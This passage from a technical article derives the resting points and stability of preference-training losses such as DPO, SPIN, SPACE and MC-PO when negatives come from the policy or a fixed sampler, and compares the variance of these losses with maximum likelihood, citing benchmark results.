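They also tested a remedy that rescales the two pushes during training to keep their ratio in the range where the winner's likelihood holds and the loser's falls. On Mistral-7B, this raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, and DDRO's from 16.5 to 36.3. The sigmoid loss already averaged 36.4 without the remedy and did not improve with it. DPO without the remedy scored 22.7 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25, so that run had probably collapsed. On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had not collapsed,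 the remedy raised DPO's average by only half a point. Keeping the winner's likelihood up seems to protect against failed runs, but it adds little when training is already going well.

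## The target when negatives come from the policy being trained

Many methods sample their negatives from the policy being trained. The implied target is then a fixed point, a policy that training leaves unchanged when the negatives are sampled from it. The target can't be defined as the minimum of a single loss, because the negatives change with the policy and the loss changes with them.

### Noise copied from the model at every step

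Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, analyzed the simplest case. A classifier learns little from noise that is easy to recognize, so Gutmann and Hyvärinen had suggested fitting a rough model first and using that as the noise. Goodfellow extended this idea by copying the model after every training step and using the copy as the noise for the next step. The expected gradient of this procedure, called self-contrastive estimation, is half the maximum likelihood gradient.

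In the notation used here, this is the sigmoid loss with one negative and $\beta = 1$, where the fresh copy is both the sampler and the reference model. The policy and the reference agree at the start of each step, so every score is zero and the loss pushes the positive up and the negative down with the same strength, 1/2. The expected step is in the direction

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] - \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(y)].$$

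The second term is zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The copy has to stay fixed while we take the derivative. If we also differentiated through the copy, the classifier would output 1/2 for all parameter values, so the gradient would be zero.

Suppose the policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, computed from one adjustable number (a logit) per response. Pushing down a sampled A lowers A's logit by 0.5 units and raises the others. Pushing down a sampled B or C raises A's logit by 0.5 units. The policy samples A half the time, so the two effects on A's logit cancel on average. The effects on B's and C's logits also cancel.

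The negative term is zero on average, so its weight doesn't matter. With $K$ fresh negatives under the summed sigmoid loss, the term is $K$ times as large but still averages to zero. The resting point is therefore $p$, without the $\log K$ shift that leaks probability when the sampler is fixed.

The loss never improves during training. Goodfellow points out that each new objective has the same value at the start of its step, because the model cannot be distinguished from a perfect copy of itself. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't mean that training has stalled.

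### The resting point with a fixed reference model

Preference training usually keeps the reference model fixed and refreshes only the negatives, so the scores are no longer zero. Training pushes down more strongly on negatives to which the policy gives a higher probability than the reference does, so the negative term no longer cancels.

To find the resting point, start from the optimum of the softmax loss with a fixed sampler, $s = \log(p/q) + c$. The loss is convex in the scores, and only these scores make its gradient zero. Training therefore rests at a policy $\pi$ only if the equation holds with $q = \pi$:

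$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} + c.$$

Collecting the terms in $\log \pi$ on the left gives $(1+\beta) \log \pi = \log p + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + c$, or

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{1/(1+\beta)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

The target is the same for every number of negatives $K$, including DPO at $K = 1$. It is a weighted geometric mean of the positive distribution $p$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Pan, Cai and colleagues' objective for a fixed sampler $q$ had a third term, $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$, which pushed the policy away from the negatives. That term has zero gradient when the negatives come from the current policy.

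The table compares this resting point with the target for fixed negatives from the reference model. Each entry gives the probabilities of A, B and C.

| β | Fixed negatives from the reference model | Negatives refreshed at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.339, 0.322, 0.339 | 0.392, 0.319, 0.289 |
| 1 | 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 | 0.339, 0.322, 0.339 |
| 0.5 | 0.049, 0.184, 0.767 | 0.289, 0.319, 0.392 |
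| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 0.222, 0.307, 0.471 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, training with fixed negatives leads to a policy that gives C 99.98% of the time, compared with 47% for refreshed negatives. Lowering $\beta$ brings the refreshed policy closer to $p$ but never past it. Refreshed negatives at $\beta$ have the same target as fixed negatives from the reference model at $1 + \beta$, which is why the entry for $\beta = 1$ in the last column matches the entry for $\beta = 2$ in the middle one.

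Refreshing the negatives also stops the policy from shifting probability onto gibberish, which the softmax loss otherwise permits. If a policy that puts 75% of its probability on gibberish also supplies the negatives, about three out of four of them will be gibberish, and the loss will lower their probability.

### How close this is to supervised fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They analyze DPO with fixed chosen responses and rejected ones from the current policy. When $\beta$ is small, the weight on each pair, $\sigma(s(y_l) - s(y_w))$, is close to $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}(s(y_l) - s(y_w))$. The constant 1/2 gives the supervised gradient on the chosen responses, since the rejected ones cancel as in self-contrastive estimation. The part with $s(y_l)$ gives a KL penalty. Their theorem combines the two:

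$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla \left( -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\log \pi(y)] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the bracketed expression has its minimum at about $(0.212, 0.304, 0.485)$, slightly closer to $p$ than the exact resting point. The difference comes from the part with $s(y_w)$, which the theorem includes in the error on the coefficient of the supervised gradient. This part is of the same order in $\beta$ as the KL penalty, and near $p$ it roughly doubles the pull towards the reference model. Pan and colleagues put the commonly used values of $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, and at those values both versions are nearly supervised fine-tuning.

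To test the theorem, they trained the same Tülu model on the best-ranked responses to each prompt, once with online DPO and once with plain supervised fine-tuning. The last row below comes from their earlier experiment, which paired the same responses with a fixed negative, the worst-ranked response to each prompt.

| Training on UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
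|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.8 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 61.6 | 79.5 |
| DPO, negatives from the current policy | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst-ranked negatives | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 80.4 |

The first two rows are close, as the theorem predicts. On Open Assistant 2 the gaps are even smaller, at most 0.6 points. Online DPO does better in nine of the ten comparisons across the two datasets, so the negatives may help a little. But we can't determine from this test whether the resting point is $p$ or the geometric mean, because the two are almost the same at small $\beta$.

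In the third row, fixed negatives did better than refreshed ones on four of the five benchmarks, including by 4.2 points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. The formulas suggest that this is because fixed negatives move the policy past the positives in whatever direction separates the two sets, which is an improvement when that direction is quality. However, the worst-ranked negatives were the losers of a comparison, so the fixed-sampler formula applies to them only loosely.

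Even with fixed negatives, much of the training's effect seems to come from the chosen responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback with DPO, then had the finished model answer held-out prompts. At earlier checkpoints, they measured how the chosen and rejected responses in a training step would each change the probability of those final answers. On prompts like the training data, the chosen responses made the final answers more likely, and the rejected ones had no clear effect. On prompts from another dataset, the rejected responses made the final answers less likely early in training and more likely later. So negatives may matter more for how the training generalizes than for behavior on familiar prompts.

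### Training in rounds

Generating new text after every step is slow, so most methods work in rounds. SPIN samples a batch of negatives from the current policy, trains on them for a while, and then repeats the process with the new policy. The last round's policy $\pi_t$ supplies the negatives and also serves as the reference model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* proves that exact minimization in each round gives

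$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y) \left( \frac{p(y)}{\pi_t(y)} \right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This is the fixed-sampler target with $\pi_t$ in both places. Take logarithms and subtract $\log p$ from both sides:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{p(y)} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) \log \frac{\pi_t(y)}{p(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

Up to normalization, each round multiplies the error in the log-probabilities by $1 - 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is zero, so the policy reaches $p$ in one round. When $\beta$ is above 1, the policy approaches $p$ gradually from one side. When $\beta$ is between 0.5 and 1, the factor is between −1 and 0, so the policy overshoots by less each round. When $\beta$ is below 0.5, each overshoot is larger than the last. The table gives C's probability over three rounds, starting from 0.20, where the correct value is 0.50.

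| β | Factor per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy gives C almost every time after the first round. C is then so common among the negatives that the second round nearly eliminates it, and the policy gives A instead.

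Keeping the original reference model and refreshing only the negatives makes exact minimization less stable. The update becomes $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,(p/\pi_t)^{1/\beta}$. The geometric mean from before, call it $\bar\pi$, satisfies the same equation with $\bar\pi$ on both sides. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\bar\pi(y)} = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi_t(y)}{\bar\pi(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

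The factor is $-1/\beta$, so the rounds converge only if $\beta$ is above 1. At $\beta = 1$ the first round takes the policy from the reference model to $p$. In the second round the negatives have the same distribution as the positives, the best score is the same for every response, and the policy returns to the reference model. It then alternates between the two forever. (Judged preferences can also make a policy oscillate, for a different reason.)

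Refreshing at every step has the same resting point but none of this instability, because each step moves the policy only slightly towards the current minimum before new negatives replace the old ones. Short rounds help in the same way. If a SPIN round moves the log-probabilities a fraction $\eta$ of the way to that round's minimum, the factor becomes $1 - \eta/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy approaches $p$ without overshooting if $\eta$ is at most 10%, and the errors grow only if $\eta$ is above 20%. With a fixed reference model, the factor is $1 - \eta(1 + 1/\beta)$ and the limits are about 9% and 18%.

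### SPIN's theorems and its schedule

The SPIN paper proves that if the last round's policy $\pi_t$ already equals $p$, it minimizes the next round's loss for any $\beta$, so the process can stop there. If $\pi_t$ differs from $p$, the paper proves that it fails to minimize the loss for some $\beta$. With the logistic loss, which SPIN uses, a fully flexible policy would move away from $\pi_t$ for every positive $\beta$, because the gradient at zero scores is proportional to $p - \pi_t$.

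Neither result shows that the process reaches $p$. The paper says its update formula confirms a natural convergence to $p$, but with exact minimization this is wrong for any $\beta$ below 0.5. The paper also recommends raising $\beta$ for stability as the policy approaches $p$, and the factor $1 - 1/\beta$ supports this recommendation.

SPIN used $\beta = 0.1$, for which exact minimization would multiply the error by $-9$ each round, yet its scores did not oscillate. The starting model was Zephyr-7B-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2 over four rounds. Probably no round came near its minimum, since each made only two passes through the data at a very small learning rate, which peaked at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The developers cut the rate to $10^{-7}$ for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ to 5 for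 the final one. At $\beta = 5$ even exact minimization would remove only a fifth of the remaining error, so the small final gain may reflect these changes as much as convergence.

The results of training longer within the first round support the same conclusion. Most of the improvement came in the first two passes, and further passes neither raised the scores much nor lowered them. If they had brought the policy near the minimum at $\beta = 0.1$, it would have given almost the same answer every time. Once a policy separates its training pairs by a wide margin, the gradient on those pairs is close to zero, which may be why training stalled well short of that minimum.

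SPIN also improved on supervised fine-tuning with the same kind of data. Another pass of supervised training on the full dataset lowered the average from 58.1 to 57.2. (SPIN's theory treats the positives as human data, but they come from UltraChat, whose dialogues were generated with OpenAI's Turbo models.) SPIN's advantage is compatible with the finding that online DPO is nearly supervised fine-tuning, because SPIN's negatives stay fixed for a whole round. Within a round, the loss amplifies differences between the positives and the old policy, so the target of a single round lies well past the resting point $p$.

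### Regularized versions of SPIN

From the second round on, SPIN also mixed in the negatives from the round before. Near $p$, this changes the recursion for the error $u_t = \log(\pi_t/p)$ to

$$u_{t+1} = u_t - \frac{u_t + u_{t-1}}{2\beta}.$$

For $\beta$ between about 0.09 and 2.9, the solutions oscillate, and their size changes by a factor of $\sqrt{1/(2\beta)}$ per round. Under exact minimization, the stability limit is still $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the errors still diverge, but the mixture reduces their growth from a factor of 9 per round to 2.2. At $\beta = 1$, the mixture slows convergence, which now takes many rounds instead of one.

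*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* tested the mixture on Gemma-2B, a smaller model, and found that it helped. With negatives from the last two policies, the average over the same six benchmarks rose from 46.7 to 47.2 and then 47.6 over three rounds. With negatives from the last policy alone, it stayed between 46.6 and 46.7. By the third round, the gap on GSM8K was 3.1 points. Some of that gap is probably noise, because the two settings' GSM8K scores already differed by 1.1 points in the first round, when only one policy is available and the settings are identical.

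Those runs also included the paper's main proposal, $\alpha$-SPIN, which replaces the reference model with a geometric mixture, $\pi_t^{\alpha}\, \pi_0^{1-\alpha}$ normalized, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The intention is to stop the policy drifting too far from where it began. The resting point follows from the same steps as before:

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{1/(1+b)}\, \pi_0(y)^{b/(1+b)}, \qquad b = \beta(1 - \alpha).$$

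The paper reports results for $\alpha = 0.95$. At that value, the exponent on the starting model is below 0.05 for any $\beta$ up to 1, so the resting point is close to $p$. Under exact minimization, the factor per round is $\alpha - 1/\beta$, which is $-9.05$ at $\beta = 0.1$, so the mixture does not stabilize the rounds either. In practice the anchoring was stronger than this. With $\alpha$ below 0.8, the policies stayed so close to the starting model that their scores barely improved. If $\beta$ was near the usual 0.1, the resting point can't explain that, and the cause must be how far training gets in each round.

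The researchers also tried fictitious play, an idea from game theory in which the negatives come equally from all earlier policies. Combined with $\alpha$-SPIN, it made writing slightly better and reasoning slightly worse. In another variant, they sampled the negatives from the geometric mixture itself so that the sampler would match the reference model. No simple token-by-token procedure samples from such a mixture, so they had to train a separate model to imitate it, and performance fell from the second round on.

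### Does SPIN's loss become vacuous?

Wang, Chen and colleagues explain SPIN's instability differently. They argue that as the policy improves, its responses come to resemble the positives. In the extreme case, the two responses in a pair are the same, the gap between their scores is zero, and the loss is constant. Every policy is then optimal, so training could end at any of them. Their method, SPACE, scores the two responses separately, which they say avoids the problem.

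If $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the same text, the DPO loss on the pair is $\log 2$ for every policy, as claimed. But the argument holds only if the responses are identical, and once the policy has reached $p$, they are only guaranteed to come from the same distribution. Two independent draws from $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$ match 38% of the time, and two long answers almost never match.

When a pair does differ, each order is equally likely, so if $d$ is the gap between the two scores, the expected loss is

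$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(d) + \log \sigma(-d)\right].$$

This is lowest at $d = 0$ and rises on both sides. SPIN's proof that $p$ is a minimum uses the same symmetry. In the running example with $\beta = 1$, staying at $p$ gives a loss of 0.693, while returning to the original reference model's probabilities gives 0.810. Minimizing the loss therefore still moves the policy back to $p$.

The proof that SPACE stays at $p$ also replaces equal distributions with identical samples. Its conclusion is still true, and SPIN already has the same property. With one negative per positive, the two methods' gradients at the start of each round differ only by a factor of $\beta$, because all scores are zero at that point.

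SPIN and SPACE still differ in two ways. Unlike SPACE's loss, SPIN's ignores the overall level of the scores, so it lets probability leak to unseen outputs. SPACE also fixes $\beta$ at 1, where exact minimization reaches $p$ in one round, while SPIN's usual $\beta = 0.1$ puts each round's target far past $p$. That seems to explain the instability better than a constant loss does.

SPACE clearly did better when Wang, Chen and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral-7B with each method for five rounds. The average below covers ten benchmarks.

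| Method and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, average | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| SPACE, average | 48.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| SPIN, GSM8K | 37.7 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 40.3 | 34.9 | 34.7 |
| SPACE, GSM8K | 37.7 | 41.3 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 45.8 | 46.0 |

SPIN's GSM8K scores fall, rise and fall again, which could mean the policy is overshooting, but benchmark scores are too indirect to confirm that. Versions of IPO and SimPO, two other losses that depend only on score gaps, also failed to improve steadily. This supports the view that scoring responses separately helps, but it doesn't distinguish that effect from the effect of $\beta$. If the SPIN runs kept the original $\beta$ of 0.1, the comparison changed both the loss and $\beta$, and a run of SPIN's loss at $\beta = 1$ would be needed to tell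 their effects apart.

The results on Zephyr-7B-SFT, SPIN's original starting model, are another reason for caution. In the SPACE paper's runs, SPIN peaked in the third round. Its average on the six benchmarks that both papers use rose by 3.8 points and then fell by 1.0, while SPACE gained 4.3 points over five rounds. But in its own paper, with the lower learning rate and higher $\beta$ at the end, SPIN gained 5.0 points in four rounds. The two papers' test set-ups differ somewhat, as their scores for the starting model show. Still, SPIN's decline seems to depend on the training schedule as well as on the loss.

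### Negatives chosen by their score

The policy can also influence the negatives without generating them. MC-PO, from Chen, Liu and colleagues, draws each negative from a fixed pool with probability proportional to $e^{s}$. It therefore favours hard negatives, which are responses that the policy makes much more likely than the reference model does, and the sampling probabilities change as the policy changes. The pool also contains the positive, and if MC-PO draws it as the negative, the pair contributes no gradient.

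With many candidates from a sampler $q$, the negatives follow a distribution proportional to $q(y)\, e^{s(y)}$. Suppose that the loss is the pairwise logistic loss of DPO. The usual condition for rest, with this distribution as the sampler, is

$$s(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)\, e^{s(y)}} + c = \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} - s(y) + c.$$

Moving $s$ to the left gives $2s = \log(p/q) + c$, so

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

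Choosing negatives this way halves the fitted log ratio, which has the same effect on the target as doubling $\beta$. In the running example with $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta = 0.1$, C's probability falls from 99.98% to 98.5%. The effect is weaker with a small pool and disappears with a single candidate, because there is no choice to make.

MC-PO was designed for a different target. It is derived from maximum likelihood, where the gradient is the score gradient at the positive minus the average score gradient over samples from the model $f \propto q\,e^{s}$. If every selected negative had the same weight, training would settle at $f = p$, which gives the full log ratio. But the logistic loss gives more weight to high-scoring negatives, so the score affects both which negative is selected and how much it is weighted.

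Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried two cruder rules, always choosing the candidate with the highest score or always the one with the lowest. More generally, suppose the probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to $e^{\gamma s}$. The same algebra then gives $(1 + \gamma)\, s = \log(p/q) + c$. Always choosing the highest score corresponds to a very large $\gamma$, which shrinks the score differences towards zero and leaves the policy at the reference model. At $\gamma = -1$ the scores cancel from the equation, so no resting point exists unless $p = q$. Without one, easy negatives keep getting easier and the score gaps grow without limit.

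In the experiments, the lowest-score rule did produce worse models and more variation between runs. But the highest-score rule did about as well as MC-PO when the pool held five good candidates, even though it should undo the training altogether with unlimited candidates. The targets for large pools evidently predict the results of short runs with five candidates poorly.

The main comparison used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt from different language models. The positive was the top-ranked answer, so these were judged data and not independent draws from $p$ and $q$. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the starting point, DPO with random negatives won 33.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 60.3% on Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult prompts. MC-PO won 35.8% and 63.8%. The gains were larger on a Mistral model, from 25.1% to 30.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and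 from 42.0% to 52.8% on Arena-Hard, but DPO's results there varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points on Arena-Hard against 2.0 for MC-PO. When the researchers added a damaged copy of the preferred answer to each pool, MC-PO won 29.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.6% for random choice. MC-PO took about 30% more training time than DPO.

The gains were smaller when all the candidates came from the model being trained. An instruction-tuned Llama model reached 66.9% on AlpacaEval 2 with MC-PO and 64.2% with DPO, and its Arena-Hard scores with the two methods differed by less than a point. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the low diversity of the candidates, since one model's answers to a prompt tend to be alike.

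The online version of MC-PO regenerates the candidates from the current policy at intervals, dividing training into three parts. This raised MC-PO's score on AlpacaEval 2 to 72.6%. Online DPO, which also regenerates its candidates but picks negatives at random, scored the same, so the improvement on that benchmark came from the fresh candidates and not from how the negatives were chosen. The choice of negatives did make a difference on Arena-Hard, where online MC-PO scored 77.7% and online DPO scored 73.3%.

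## What the number of negatives changes

The softmax loss has the same implied target with one negative as with a hundred, whether the negatives come from a fixed sampler or from the current policy. That result assumes unlimited data, training that runs to the optimum, and a model that can set every score freely. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the number of negatives $K$ still affects the policy that training produces.

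### Which errors the loss penalizes

When a model cannot reach the optimum, $K$ affects which errors increase the loss the most. The scores $s$ define a distribution $f(y) \propto q(y)\,e^{s(y)}$, which is the sampler reweighted by the exponential of the score, as in the likelihood view of the softmax loss. When the reference model is the sampler and $\beta = 1$, $f$ is the policy.

Put the positive and the $K$ negatives in random order. Let $M_p$ be the distribution of the resulting list when the positive comes from $p$, and $M_f$ its distribution if the positive came from $f$ instead. Now consider the list together with the position of the positive. The negatives are the same in both cases, so the KL divergence between the two joint distributions is just $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, f)$. The chain rule for KL splits this quantity into the divergence between the lists, $\mathrm{KL}(M_p \,\|\, M_f)$,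 plus the average divergence between the correct and the predicted probabilities for the position. That last part is exactly how far the softmax loss lies above its minimum, since the loss is a cross-entropy on the position. Therefore

$$L(s) - L_{\min} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, f) - \mathrm{KL}(M_p \,\|\, M_f).$$

Maximum likelihood would minimize the first term alone. The second term reduces the loss by an amount that shrinks as $K$ grows, because a single response from $p$ or $f$ affects a long list less than a short one. As $K$ goes to infinity, this reduction goes to zero and training becomes maximum likelihood for $f$.

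With few negatives, the discount can change which of two imperfect policies has the lower loss. Suppose two good answers each make up 45% of the positives and 1% of the sampler's output, while a bad answer makes up 10% of the positives and 98% of the sampler's output. The sampler is the reference model, $\beta = 1$, and the model can reach only the two policies in the table. The last two columns show how far each policy's loss is above the lowest possible loss.

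| Policy | Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Bad answer | Excess, K = 1 | Excess, many negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% | 0.0017 | 0.129 |
| Too often bad | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.0030 | 0.116 |

The uneven policy has a lower loss than the other one under DPO but a higher loss under maximum likelihood. Only 0.9% of DPO's pairs contain both good answers, so the balance between them hardly affects its loss. A longer list is more likely to contain both. With a weak sampler, optimizing with a small $K$ therefore mostly trains the model to avoid the sampler's usual answers and gives it little information about the proportions among the better ones.

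### The ceiling of log(K+1)

At the start of training, every score is zero, so the model assigns equal probability to all $K+1$ responses and the loss is $\log(K+1)$. Because the loss cannot fall below zero, training can reduce it by at most $\log(K+1)$, however different the two sources are.

The exact size of the possible drop follows from the formula above. Zero scores mean $f = q$, and so

$$\log(K+1) - L_{\min} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - \mathrm{KL}(M_p \,\|\, M_q),$$

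where $M_q$ is the distribution of $K+1$ independent draws from the sampler.

For DPO this drop is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. A pair $(a, b)$ has probability $P_1 = p(a)\,q(b)$ if the positive comes first and $P_2 = q(a)\,p(b)$ if it comes second. Let $M = (P_1 + P_2)/2$. The best prediction that the positive is first is $P_1/(P_1 + P_2)$, so

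$$L_{\min} = -\mathbb{E}_{P_1}\left[\log \frac{P_1}{2M}\right] = \log 2 - \mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, M).$$

Swapping the two positions turns $P_1$ into $P_2$ and leaves $M$ unchanged, so $\mathrm{KL}(P_2 \,\|\, M) = \mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, M)$. The drop is therefore the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two orderings of the pair, not between $p$ and $q$.

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove the general version, in which the drop is the average divergence of the $K+1$ possible arrangements from their mixture. Their target is the common practice of reading the softmax loss as an estimate of mutual information, which is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ over prompts when $q$ is the overall distribution of responses. They show that the loss stays short of the KL divergence at every finite $K$, even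 when the ceiling is high enough. If the divergence is 2 bits, three negatives give a ceiling of 2 bits, but the loss can register at most 1.19 of them. With 63 negatives it can register 1.93. (Their $K$ includes the positive, so they write these cases as 4 and 64.)

In the running example with A, B and C, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is 0.275 using natural logarithms. The largest possible drop in the loss is 0.125 with one negative, 0.212 with four and 0.256 with 16.

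Whole responses usually differ by much more. A divergence of 10 is plausible for 100 tokens, and raising the ceiling to 10 would take about 22,000 negatives. DPO's ceiling is 0.69. Its optimum is still at the correct density ratio, but the loss is nearly flat for a long way around it, so a policy can bring the loss close to zero while its scores are far from correct. A near-zero DPO loss is evidence that the policy can separate the two sources, but it is almost no evidence that the policy has learned how much likelier each response is under one source than under the other.

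Ryu and colleagues also modify the loss so that it fits the ratio itself. They add an "anchor", a class of lists with no positive, which the classifier must also recognize. Adding a constant to every score now changes the predictions, so the best $e^{s}$ is exactly $p/q$. The method reduces to the sigmoid form of noise-contrastive estimation when each list has a single response, and to the softmax loss when the anchor is removed. In their experiments, the anchor gave the most accurate estimates of mutual information but did not improve the representations learned for other tasks, where ratios up to a constant were evidently good enough.

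### How much data the estimate needs

Statisticians compare estimators by their asymptotic variance. For a large dataset of $n$ examples, the average squared error of a well-behaved estimate is close to $c/n$, where the constant $c$ is the asymptotic variance. Under standard conditions, maximum likelihood has the lowest possible asymptotic variance.

Ma and Collins prove that both losses approach this limit as $K$ grows. Above some minimum $K$, the softmax loss is within $C/\sqrt{K}$ of maximum likelihood and the sigmoid loss within $C/K$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem. These are upper bounds, so they don't establish that the softmax loss makes worse use of its negatives. The softmax bound is loose in at least one important case, where the sampler already matches the data.

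*Noise contrastive estimation: asymptotics, comparison with MC-MLE* (Riou-Durand and Chopin, 2018) shows that in that case the sigmoid loss, corrected for $K$ and with a free constant, has a variance exactly $1 + 1/K$ times that of maximum likelihood. A short derivation gives the same factor for the softmax loss.

Let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\log f(y)$ with respect to the parameters. At the true parameters, $g$ has mean zero over the data and a covariance $I$, called the Fisher information. Maximum likelihood has asymptotic variance $I^{-1}$. If the sampler equals the data distribution, the correct scores are all equal, and each of the $K+1$ responses has probability $1/(K+1)$ of being the positive. The gradient of the log-likelihood for one list is then $g$ at the positive minus the average of $g$ over the whole list. The positive enters with weight $K/(K+1)$ and each negative with weight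 $-1/(K+1)$, so the covariance is

$$\left(\frac{K}{K+1}\right)^2 I + K \left(\frac{1}{K+1}\right)^2 I = \frac{K}{K+1}\, I.$$

The softmax loss is the negative log-likelihood of the positive's position among the candidates. The estimator that minimizes it therefore has an asymptotic variance equal to the inverse of that likelihood's Fisher information matrix, which is $(1 + 1/K)\, I^{-1}$.

The variance factor is 2 with one negative, 1.25 with four and 1.06 with 16. Going from one negative to four removes three quarters of the variance that adding negatives can remove. Going from 16 to infinitely many would lower the total variance by only 6%.

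Applying this to language models is odd because their probabilities are already normalized, so maximum likelihood, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, can be used without extra computation. When the reference model is the sampler and $\beta = 1$, the softmax loss and supervised fine-tuning have the same target, $p$, and by this measure the negatives only add noise. Using negatives therefore makes sense only if we want a different target or if they help in a run that stops early.

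The factor also gives a rule for dividing a budget. If a positive costs 1 and a negative costs $c$, a fixed budget buys a number of lists proportional to $1/(1 + cK)$, and the final variance is proportional to

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)(1 + cK) = 1 + c + cK + \frac{1}{K}.$$

This is lowest at $K = 1/\sqrt{c}$. The best number of negatives is 10 if a human-written answer costs 100 times as much as a generated one, and 1 if they cost the same. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) also finds that 1 is best for the sigmoid loss when the total number of samples is fixed and the noise matches the data.

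### What a poor sampler costs

These factors assume a sampler that matches the positives. A mismatch can cost far more than a small $K$ does. Sort all responses into good and bad, and suppose that training has to estimate only the odds of a good answer. Let $p$ be the share of good answers among the positives and $q$ their share among the negatives. With one negative, a pair carries information only if it contains one answer of each kind. The good answer is the positive with probability $p(1-q)$ and the bad one with probability $q(1-p)$. The information in the average pair is the product of these two numbers divided by their sum, compared with $p(1-p)$ for maximum likelihood. Dividing the second by the first gives the variance factor

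$$\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For more negatives, let $P$ be the probability that the positive is a good answer, given the whole list. The information is the average of $P(1-P)$ over all possible lists. The table shows the resulting factors when half of the positives are good.

| Good answers from the sampler | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
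| 1% | 50.5 | 13.2 | 3.9 |

In the last row, the variance is almost four times as high as under maximum likelihood, even with 16 negatives. In most lists all 16 are bad, so the model can pick out a good positive with only a rough estimate of the odds. Extra negatives therefore help most when the sampler is poor, although that is also when each one is least informative.

The choice of loss also matters. Riou-Durand and Chopin compared noise-contrastive estimation with an older method that uses the artificial samples only to estimate the normalizing constant and then maximizes the resulting likelihood. They prove that noise-contrastive estimation never has higher variance than the older method when the samples are independent. They also tested both methods on 1,000 draws from a three-dimensional truncated Gaussian, with between 1 and 100 artificial samples for each real one. Noise-contrastive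 estimation had the largest advantage when the artificial samples were few or came from a badly chosen distribution.

Under the two-answer formula, the variance factor is lowest when the sampler's odds are the square root of the data's odds. If good answers make up 10% of the positives, the best sampler gives good answers 25% of the time and has a factor of 1.6, while a sampler that matches the data has a factor of 2. The best sampler produces the rare answer more often than the data do, so more of the pairs contain one answer of each kind.

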